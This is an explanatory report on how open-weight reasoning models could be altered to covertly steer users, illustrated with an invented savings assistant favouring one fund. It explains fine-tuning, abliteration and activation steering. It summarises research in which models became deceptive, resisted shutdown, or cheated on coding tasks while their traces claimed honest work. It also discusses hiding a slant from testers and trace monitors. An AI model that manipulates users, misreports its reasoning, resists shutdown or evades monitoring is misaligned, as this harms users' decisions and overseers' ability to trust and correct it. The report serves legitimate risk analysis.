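# Open-weight reasoning models and the risk of modified reasoning that subtly manipulates users

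## What are open-weight reasoning models, and what counts as subtle manipulation?

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and whose developer has published the model file so that anyone can download, run and change it. Companies like these models because they tend to cost less than closed ones and can be adapted to a company's own business. But the copy a person talks to may not be the one the developer tested. Someone may have changed how it reasons so that it steers people while still seeming helpful.

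### Weights, reasoning traces and open source

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it processes the text it receives. The model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has about 117 billion of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the finished file is about 65 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. Someone who wants to change the model can start from that file and doesn't have to repeat the original training. One common method is fine-tuning, which alters the weights by training the finished model further on new data or rewards. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, which lets software send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

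A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The amount of reasoning can greatly affect the answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for schools, gpt-oss-120b answered 56.3% of the problems correctly at its low reasoning setting and 95.8% at its high one. If more reasoning changes the answers that much, different reasoning could plausibly lead to different advice. gpt-oss-120b writes its trace and its answer into separate channels, and OpenAI intends only the answer channel for users, so a person who chats with a product may never see the reasoning. Whether a trace states what actually led to the answer (its faithfulness) is a separate, large problem.

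People often call these models "open source", but that label is usually inaccurate. The best-known definition, from the Open Source Initiative, asks developers for the code and an account of the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, reviewed 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The press uses the term more loosely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* treats public source code as enough and describes Kimi, a Chinese family of models, as both open-source and open-weight. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), Lambert and Brand, two analysts who track the field, choose "open-weight" as the most precise term.

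Outsiders can freely change open-weight models but have difficulty tracing the causes of their behaviour. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone do not give people what they need to study and modify a system. In practice, people already modify these models. CBS News counted more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, for "abliterated", the label for copies from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Studying the models is harder, because a downloader who finds that one leans toward some product does not have the training data to search for the cause.

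Licences do little to limit this. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon's licence for its model Ergo lets anyone run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute it, subject to an acceptable use policy. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a similar licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with two commercial conditions. Companies that sell access to the model and bill more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the model's name in their interface. The licence doesn't require this of smaller products, so their users may never learn which model they are talking to.

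### The strongest open models, and how many people use them

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, it counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made headlines in January 2025, was 130 days behind when it was released. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have had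 equally good models in private for longer, so these figures are lower bounds on the real lag.

His ranking includes open-weight models of every kind, though reasoning is now a selling point. Amazon (2026), for example, introduced Ergo as "an agentic reasoning model" (agentic meaning that it carries out tasks with software tools). The gap also depends on what one measures. Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla estimated it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete and using data up to 1 September. Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On software tasks that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training, the model scored 65.4, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

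Manipulation doesn't particularly require those skills. It happens in conversation, where the gap looks smaller. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week of 16–22 November with a rating of 1527. The highest-ranked Chinese model was the older Kimi K3, 22nd with 1488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings. Under the standard rating formula, that 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. These votes don't measure how much an answer influences people, but an open-weight model that users find nearly as agreeable as the best closed one is good enough to give advice that people will listen to.

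Few people can run the leading open models themselves. Kimi K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reported that, on Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Hobbyists and small firms therefore download and alter small models on their own machines, while most people will only use the large ones through a company with a data centre.

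Download counts give only a rough idea of how many people use open-weight models. Lambert and Brand tallied 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the total for the roughly 1,500 models they track at over 3 billion. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about three quarters of downloads. The data count every request for a model's file as a download, including many from automated software tests, so they can overstate use. They can also understate it, since a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. The counts don't separate reasoning models from other models. Lambert and Brand's figures on derivatives, the altered copies that people upload, bear more directly on modification. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

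OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of its ten most-used models in August were open-weight, according to a Mozilla count in Tom's Hardware. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz puts open models' share of the text processed there at 69.1%, but cautions that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put their share of real-world use at roughly a third in July 2026. That lower figure is probably more accurate for the general public, because developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily and have good reason to pick cheap ones.

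Developers also try open models more readily than they ship them. In a survey from May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla found that 79% of developers who were adding AI to their software used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of the open-model users ran them in a finished product, against 63% for closed models. That may change on price alone. The European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from closed coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and reports a 90% cut in its coding costs, and nearly six in ten executives in a Capgemini survey planned to use more open-weight models over the coming year, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

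### Persuasion, deception, bias and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including honest argument. Deception usually means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Bias is a consistent tendency in one direction, whether or not anyone put it there.

Manipulation overlaps with all of these but is distinct from each. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for measuring manipulation in language models, defines it as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses a person's deliberation and serves the manipulator's own goals. This definition doesn't require lying. An adviser can manipulate a client using only true statements, by dwelling on one fund's good years and not mentioning its fees.

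Subtle manipulation is narrower still. It is influence toward a goal that the user has not been told about, by means that are hard to notice and that bypass or mislead the user's judgement. Four cases show what this definition includes and excludes.

A financial adviser who says openly that she thinks the Alder Fund (an invented name) is the best choice, and argues for it, is using persuasion. She may be wrong, even badly biased, but the client knows her aim and can discount her advice accordingly.

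Now suppose that the fund secretly pays her and she lets the money shape her advice. This is the clearest example of subtle manipulation. The client believes her opinion is disinterested and trusts it accordingly. Everything she tells him may be true. Even if Alder is a decent fund, that doesn't help much, because he has still lost the chance to judge her advice knowing that she was paid.

A model can also repeat a slant in its training data. Suppose it recommends Alder too often because the data contained far more of Alder's marketing than of anyone else's. The saver loses as much money as in the previous case, but this is bias because nobody has a goal. It would become something worse if the developer discovered the slant and kept it because Alder was a good customer.

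Flattery is harder to classify. A chatbot might tell a saver that his plan is shrewd, which makes him feel clever and stop asking questions. Yue and colleagues count flattery as manipulation. Two of the 15 strategies they score are forms of sycophancy, and one of those was among the most common. Whether flattery meets the narrower definition depends on where it came from. If a company trained its chatbot to flatter because flattered customers stay longer or spend more, there is an undisclosed goal and a means that bypasses the user's judgement. If the chatbot learned to flatter because people who rated answers during training preferred pleasant ones, there may be no goal beyond pleasing the raters. Some flattery is also too obvious to count as subtle manipulation.

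Whether the last two cases count as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent, and scholars disagree about that. Those who think it does argue that many things mislead us without manipulating us, such as a badly drawn map or a run of good weather, so the word loses its point without intent. Others reply that people often manipulate each other out of habit, and that the damage to the person's judgement is the same. The question is harder for models, because nobody agrees on what it would mean for a model to intend something. One alternative is to look at incentives and ask whether training rewarded the model for influencing people in this way. Yue and colleagues cite an earlier account by Carroll that considers incentives, intent, covertness and harm together. In their own tests, they let the judge read the model's written thoughts as well as its replies to look for signs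 of strategy, which works only to the extent that those thoughts are faithful.

The question of intent is usually simpler for modified models, because the goal can belong to a person. If someone altered the model to favour Alder, that person's intent is enough, and it doesn't matter whether the model has any of its own.

One result from the benchmark suggests that subtle manipulation is the right kind to focus on. Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios each, including consumer advice, with four turns of conversation per scenario. Flat denial of facts never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, while quieter strategies such as obfuscation appeared regularly. This evidence is indirect because nobody had retrained the models to manipulate users. Instead, an instruction hidden from the user set the assistant's main objective in each scenario. Another language model played the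 user, and a language model also scored the conversations.

### A savings assistant, and who could tilt it

Suppose a company offers a savings app. A customer enters her age, her income and when she will need the money, and an assistant compares a few funds and suggests one. The company downloaded the assistant's underlying model, an open-weight reasoning model that someone else had fine-tuned for personal finance. The assistant's answers are polite and well informed, and they favor the Alder Fund. Its reasoning gives slightly too much weight to Alder's recent returns and slightly too little to Alder's fees.

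Even a slight lean toward Alder can cost the customer a lot. If Alder charges 1% a year, a rival charges 0.2%, and both earn 6% before charges, $10,000 grows over 30 years to about $43,200 with Alder and about $54,300 with the rival. The customer sees one reasonable-sounding recommendation and can't compare its outcome with what would have happened under different advice.

Several parties stand between the original training run and that recommendation, and each has its own opportunity to introduce a lean.

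| Actor | Part in the example | Where a lean could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the reasoning model and publishes its weights | The training data, or the behaviour that training rewards |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes a copy for personal finance and uploads it | The weights of that copy |
| Host | Runs the copy on its servers and sells access | The file it loads, or text it adds to requests on their way to the model |
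| Deployer | Puts the assistant in front of savers | Its standing instructions, the fund documents it supplies, or more fine-tuning |
| User | Asks where to put her savings | Her own wording of the question |

One party often fills several of these roles. A bank with its own data centre can be modifier, host and deployer at once, and so can an enthusiast with a laptop. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of the biggest hosts, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, a figure taken from the company's own announcement. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

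A bias in a model's weights reaches everyone who downloads the file and carries over into any copies they make, whereas a bias in a deployer's instructions affects only that one product, and the deployer can delete it in a minute. The original developer can do very little about a bias in the weights. OpenAI acknowledges that once it has released a model, it cannot add protections to other people's copies or revoke access to them, and that the many others who build on the model will make their own decisions about safety.

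### Who wants the lean

The same slanted recommendation can come about in three quite different ways.

The deployer may want the manipulation. For example, the savings company might take money from Alder's managers and either modify the model to favor Alder or look for a copy that already does. This is like the secretly paid adviser, except that software gives the advice and can reach as many clients as the app attracts. Any check that relies on the deployer's good faith is useless here, because the deployer controls the product and knows what it does.

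Or the uploader may have deceived the deployer. The company chose the finance model because it scored well in tests and was free, and didn't know that the person who uploaded it had an interest in Alder. In that case the company is a victim along with its customers. Its reputation is at risk, so it has good reason to inspect what it downloads, though it may not know how.

The slant may also be unintentional. It may have come from the training data, or a modifier may have fine-tuned the model on conversations that ended in a sale and made it a pushier adviser than he intended. By the definition above this is bias, but the savers are no better off. An ordinary test has a fair chance of finding this kind of slant because nobody has tried to hide it, while someone who adds a slant on purpose can also hide it during testing.

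### What has to be true for the risk to be real

The danger of the deliberate cases rests on three claims, and all of them have to hold.

1. Someone can change a released model's reasoning in a direction of their choosing, and leave it competent enough that people go on using it.
2. The changed advice moves people, so that they do something they would not have done after talking to an unaltered copy.
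3. The change goes unnoticed by the user, by the deployer (unless the deployer is in on it), and by anyone who monitors the reasoning or the answers.

The second claim is weaker than it may seem. If 10,000 people use the savings assistant, and 30% would choose Alder after neutral advice but 34% choose it after slanted advice, the alteration has led 400 more people to choose Alder. None of them could point to the sentence that changed their choice, and most of the people who bought Alder would have bought it anyway. The effect is visible only in the totals, which individual savers don't see.

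The second and third claims also conflict. A model that pushes Alder on everybody would move more money, but somebody would soon complain. A modifier who wants to stay hidden has to use a weaker push, and then needs many users to make it worthwhile.

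## How can a released model's reasoning be changed?

Anyone who has a model's weights can change how it reasons by training it further, merging it with another model, editing its weights directly, or altering its internal state while it runs. These methods vary widely in cost and precision, and in whether they change the reasoning that leads to an answer or only the answer. That last difference matters a great deal for detecting the change by reading the reasoning trace.

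The evidence is mostly indirect. Researchers usually train models to give harmful advice or write unsafe code, because those behaviours are easy to measure, and many of the models they use don't write reasoning traces. None of the experiments below trained a reasoning model to slightly favour one product, as the savings assistant does with the Alder Fund. They show how training changes a model's behaviour but don't measure whether the changed advice would persuade anyone.

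### Training on examples and on rewards

Supervised fine-tuning teaches by example. The modifier supplies questions along with the responses he wants, and training adjusts the weights until the model is likely to produce responses like them. For a reasoning model, each example can contain a trace as well as an answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of this kind of training, describe the usual target as the trace followed by the answer, joined into one piece of text. Training then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

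L = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + log p(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) + …]

Here x is the question, t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token in the example.

This formula doesn't check whether the answer follows from the trace. A model often learns to connect the two because the trace helps to predict the answer, but training doesn't require it. Chen and colleagues list mismatches between trace and answer as one of the two major challenges for this approach, and report more of them when training teaches reasoning and answering as separate tasks. In another variant, the model answers first and explains afterwards, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. *Language models transmit behavioural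 traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary-looking text from one model can pass a bias to another built on the same base, so examples don't have to look slanted to have an effect.

In reinforcement learning, the modifier supplies a way to score responses instead of example responses. The model writes many attempts at each question, a simple program or another language model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Even if the grader scores only the answers, the reasoning traces change too, because whatever reasoning came before the rewarded answers becomes more common. The model can therefore learn to produce slanted arguments without anyone writing examples of them.

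In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate responses in one of four areas: code, health, law or car maintenance. In many of these runs, the model also began to give malicious or unethical replies to unrelated questions. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning traces, whereas the retrained versions sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". The graders had scored only the accuracy of the responses, so no such character was specified in the training.

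### Adapters, merging and abliteration

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a modifier trains while leaving the original ones alone. It is a way of storing a change, so either examples or rewards can be used to train it. In the most common design, a layer's table of weights W becomes

W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. The thinnest possible adapter has one column in B and one row in A, or 10,000 numbers, which is 0.04% as many.

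Such a small change can alter a model's behaviour broadly. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which a single rank-1 adapter produced harmful behaviour well outside the training topic. Someone modifying the model can share the adapter as a separate file, which a host can load or leave out, or can permanently add BA to W, so that the result looks like any other full model.

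Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones that started from the same base. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. It requires no training and little computing power, so hobbyists can do it easily. The merged model tends to show some of each parent's behaviour, but how much of each is hard to predict. If one parent leans toward Alder, the lean might fade or survive intact, and the person who merged the models may not know that the parent had it.

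Abliteration is more targeted. Arditi and others, cited by Betley and colleagues, found that one direction in a model's internal state largely controls whether it refuses a request. Someone who finds that direction can edit the weights so that the model can no longer write to it, and the model then rarely refuses. Its reasoning trace no longer includes any discussion of whether to comply, and its answer does what the user asked.

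Abliteration removes a model's refusals, which makes it more obedient to its user. It doesn't necessarily make the model manipulative, because subtle manipulation serves someone else's goal. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but didn't show the broad misbehaviour that came from training on unsafe code.

### Activation steering

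Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that flow through the model as it works. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, write the operation as

h' = h + α‖h‖v̂

The symbols mean the following:

- h is the model's internal state at one layer while it processes one token. It is a list of numbers, often several thousand long.
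- v̂ is the direction of the push, scaled to have a length of 1. Shi and colleagues find it by running the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and averaging the differences between the internal states.
- ‖h‖ is the length of h, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
- α is the strength of the push, as a fraction of the length of h. A negative α pushes the opposite way.
- h' is the changed state, which goes on to the next layer.

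Suppose the state has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), so its length is 5. With v̂ = (1, 0) and α = 0.2, the push has length 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the new state is (4, 4).

Multiplying by ‖h‖ makes strengths comparable between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering and sycophancy, uses h' = h + αv, without this factor, and its main comparison sets α at 2,000 for a Gemma model and 200 for a Qwen model. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead scales the push by the average length of the internal states over a set of reference texts.

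Steering can act on the reasoning itself. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), researchers found directions for particular reasoning habits, such as reconsidering a step or expressing uncertainty. Steering along one of these directions made the habit more common in the traces, and steering the opposite way made it less common. A savings assistant steered to express less uncertainty could sound more convincing without mentioning any particular fund, although the researchers didn't test how people respond.

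However, strong steering damages the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering at a range of strengths. For most traits, the desired behaviour peaked at a moderate strength and then declined, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant as the strength increased. This makes steering better suited to a broad trait like agreeableness than to a precise instruction about one fund.

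Steering also lasts only while someone applies it. *The Geometry of Persona* (2025) contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, which alters the weights permanently. Steering is therefore more useful to a host, who controls the running model, than to a modifier who only uploads a file.

The methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Cost | Precision | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Moderate: examples, plus enough memory for training | Good on questions like the examples, uncertain elsewhere | Stays in the weights, though later training may weaken it |
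| Reinforcement learning | High: the model writes many attempts at each question | Follows the grader, including the grader's mistakes | Stays in the weights, though later training may weaken it |
| Adapter | Lower than training all the weights | Depends on the examples or rewards that train it | Removable as a separate file, permanent once added to the weights |
| Merging | Very low: no training | Poor, because the parents' behaviours mix unpredictably | Stays in the weights |
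| Abliteration | Low: some test runs and an edit | Good for refusals, little use for a particular opinion | Stays in the weights |
| Activation steering | Low: some test runs, then a little extra work for every token | Fair for broad traits, poor for specific claims | Lasts only while the host applies it |

A modifier who wants a specific lean that survives being copied would most likely use fine-tuning, with or without an adapter.

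### What "modified reasoning" can mean

Imagine that three modified copies of the savings assistant all favour Alder.

In one copy, the changed reasoning gives the Alder fund's recent returns too much weight and its fees too little, which leads the model to recommend Alder. If someone corrected the weighting in the trace and let the model continue from there, it would recommend the cheaper fund.

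Another copy will recommend Alder whatever it writes first, and its reasoning rationalises the choice. The trace might be the same word for word, giving too much weight to returns and neglecting fees. But if someone corrected the weighing, the model would give another reason or ignore the correction, and still recommend Alder.

The last copy reasons exactly like the original. In its trace, it compares the funds fairly and perhaps concludes that they suit different savers. Only the wording of the answer has changed. It describes Alder first, in warm terms, and mentions Alder's fee in a subordinate clause near the end.

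Strictly speaking, only the copy whose answer depends on its altered reasoning has a modified reasoning process. People tend to use the phrase for all three copies, because in each case someone has altered a reasoning model and its advice has changed. This loose usage can give false comfort by suggesting that a careful reader could always find the slant in the trace. The trace of the copy with altered wording contains no slant. A reader could find the bad argument in the trace of the copy that rationalises, but fixing that argument would not fix the model.

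The training method doesn't determine whether a modified model's answers will depend on its written reasoning. Training on slanted traces may produce reasoning that leads to the answer, but it may also teach the model to write such traces without relying on them. Training on answers alone leaves the reasoning uncontrolled, as in the most relevant experiment so far.

### Thought Crime: training without reasoning, testing with it

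That experiment grew out of an accidental discovery. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, on 6,000 coding tasks with unsafe code as the answers. The fine-tuned model wrote unsafe code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as advice to commit crimes or claims that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The researchers gave the name emergent misalignment to this effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many other areas.

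In June 2025, Chua, Betley and colleagues tested in *Thought Crime* whether the same thing happens to reasoning models, which might be less prone to it because their reasoning could expose a bad answer before they give it. They used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and repeated the general finding on a version of DeepSeek-R1. They wrote three sets of subtly harmful advice, on medicine, law and computer security. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, so the training examples contained only questions and bad answers, and switched the reasoning back on for the tests.

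The model became broadly misaligned anyway. It resisted shutdown in 10% of tests, up from 0% before the fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its rate of false answers rose by 45%. It also gave deceptive answers and expressed a wish for tyrannical control. A control model, fine-tuned on correct medical advice, was misaligned much less often. When the researchers pressured the control model to lie, it was less deceptive than the original.

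Two kinds of reasoning traces led to bad answers. In some, the model openly planned to deceive, for example by writing that it would trick the user. In others, it gave innocent-sounding but false reasons for a harmful answer, such as that five sleeping pills at once is a normal dose. The kind of trace depended on the task and the prompt.

The model might have given false reasons because the training had overwritten what it had learned about medicine, or it might have kept the correct facts but given false ones as the assistant. Chua and colleagues tested this by asking the model the pill question in a format without the usual labels for user and assistant. It answered correctly as often as before the fine-tuning. The facts about sleeping pills were still in the weights, and the false reasoning came from the assistant role, which the training had altered.

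This is the best available evidence that a modifier can change a reasoning model's answers and get matching reasoning without supplying any. The false traces look like those of the rationalising copy of the savings assistant, though the test doesn't prove that the answer came first. The set-up is also realistic in that many training datasets contain no traces, so a small firm that fine-tunes a reasoning model on its old customer conversations may well do the same thing.

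The experiment is less informative about subtle manipulation, because dangerous medical advice and resistance to shutdown are much easier to spot than a slight preference for one fund. Chua and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning for later work.

### Attempts to replicate the effect

Researchers have since tested emergent misalignment in general more than this particular design. Several reproduced emergent misalignment in 2026, but the effect now looks less uniform than it did at first.

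*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) clearly replicates this result. The researchers trained four models on different mixes of text, including some meant to make the models better behaved from the start. They then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of the three sets, and the better-behaved models were no more resistant than the others.

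The closest test on reasoning models gave weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. To repeat an earlier Anthropic result with publicly available models and tools, they used the open-weight families Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. The models often learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was neither high nor consistent. One small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's original questions. When gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, its overall misalignment barely rose in one set-up and fell in another.

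Golechha and colleagues also found that, under one common training setting, an Olmo model kept cheating while its reasoning trace described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Nobody had trained it to write misleading traces.

These measurements can be misleading, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which isn't a reasoning model, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and even protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The effect was real, but it depended on surface features of the data unrelated to the quality of the advice.

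### Why a narrow change spreads

Researchers have three main, partly conflicting explanations for why training a model on bad medical advice can make it resist being shut down.

The most popular explanation is that training strengthens a general character that the model had already learned. A language model is trained on a lot of text by and about villains, cheats and cranks. If the new examples look like something such a character would write, training may fit them most easily by making the assistant more like that character everywhere. One of Betley's control experiments supports this. The user in the training examples explicitly asked for unsafe code, for instance to teach a class, so writing it no longer implied bad intent. Training on the same code then produced no similar misalignment.

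Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment, and named the most important one the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. Because changing the feature changed the behaviour, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

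Another explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. To give bad advice about medicine but good advice about everything else, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine, and the limit is unnecessary if it gives bad advice in general. Soligo and others took this view in 2026.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads mostly to questions that resemble the training data. This is the main challenge to the idea that such training gives a model an evil character. They fine-tuned models from several families on four sets of bad examples, then asked them 822 ordinary chat questions. They also measured how far each question lay from the training examples in the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The further away a question was, the less harmful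 the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. This pattern held in all 12 combinations of model and data. Another language model scored the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of about 0.6).

Li and colleagues also showed that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They then compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different fine-tuned models. The directions were similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but neither was close to the direction from unsafe code. Removing the unsafe-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

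These results rule out a single switch for misbehaviour that works in every model, but they don't refute Wang's finding, because a feature can control misalignment in models trained on advice without doing so in all models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly, and that the original model's internal state partly predicts where it spreads. The exact mechanism is unsettled, and in October *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) still treated it as unclear whether separately fine-tuned models misbehave through the same components.

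This suggests that the savings assistant's bias toward Alder would spread first to similar requests, such as questions about pensions or insurance, and only later, if at all, to recipes or computer code. A mild bias might not spread the way bad advice does, since it needn't imply ill intent. But an odd preference can spread too. Li and colleagues included a set of examples, first used by another researcher, that expressed only unpopular tastes in things like music, and a model trained on them also gave misaligned answers.

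### What limits a modifier

Bad behaviour that spreads beyond its intended topic is a problem for the modifier as well as the user. Someone who wants a model to quietly favour Alder doesn't want it to recommend bank robbery to a customer who needs money. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on bad advice about personal finance, among other topics, caused broad misalignment, and that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. Stronger models may have worse side effects, since Betley and colleagues saw little misalignment in weaker models and the most in GPT-4.1.

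Someone modifying a model can reduce the visible side effects, though perhaps not remove them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of bad and ordinary examples. The models looked normal in standard tests but still misbehaved in situations that resembled the bad examples.

Even well-meant changes can have side effects. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on school mathematics with worked reasoning became more willing to follow malicious requests. A company that fine-tunes a model to reason better about interest rates could also change the model's behaviour in ways the company doesn't think to check.

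A model's reasoning can be changed without much loss of capability. Wang's team did find that longer reinforcement learning made o3-mini increasingly incoherent, and they had to pick versions from earlier in training. But Chua and colleagues report that their advice data preserved the model's capabilities. A bias that affects only close choices between funds should do even less damage, because the model can still give its usual answer to almost every question.

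The change may also not last, because a deployer who fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own purposes can weaken a slant without knowing it is there. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by unsafe code, as far as their tests could show, with only 200 harmless examples. But in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, some misbehaviour remained in particular contexts even after 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Neither team studied a commercial slant, which ordinary training data might not contradict.

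Very large models take a lot of computing power to train. By a common rule of thumb, training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer has to store corrections and running averages along with the weights themselves. That is about 1.9 terabytes for gpt-oss-120b and nearly 18 terabytes for Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights. Even with the resources of a government institute, Golechha and colleagues chose gpt-oss partly because they could afford to train it.

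Adapters reduce the memory required, though the computer still has to hold the whole model. Some companies also rent out hardware or run the training for customers. Dubiński and colleagues, a team from universities and small research groups, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights. Compute requirements are therefore unlikely to stop a company or a government, and mainly limit people with ordinary computers to small models.

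## How far can a modified model move people, and do they notice?

A nine-minute conversation with a language model can move people's political opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. When researchers told chatbots to promote certain products and hide the promotion, the chatbots changed what many shoppers chose, and few shoppers noticed. This evidence is indirect for modified reasoning models, because in almost all of these experiments the researchers gave an ordinary model its aim in a prompt instead of retraining it, and many of the models don't write reasoning traces.

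### How far a conversation moves opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular stance, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

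Across all the versions the researchers tested, the average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who disagreed at the start. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message it wrote. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

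A fading effect is reassuring in politics, where the vote may be months away, but less so for the savings assistant. A customer may buy the Alder Fund the same afternoon and hold it for 30 years without reconsidering.

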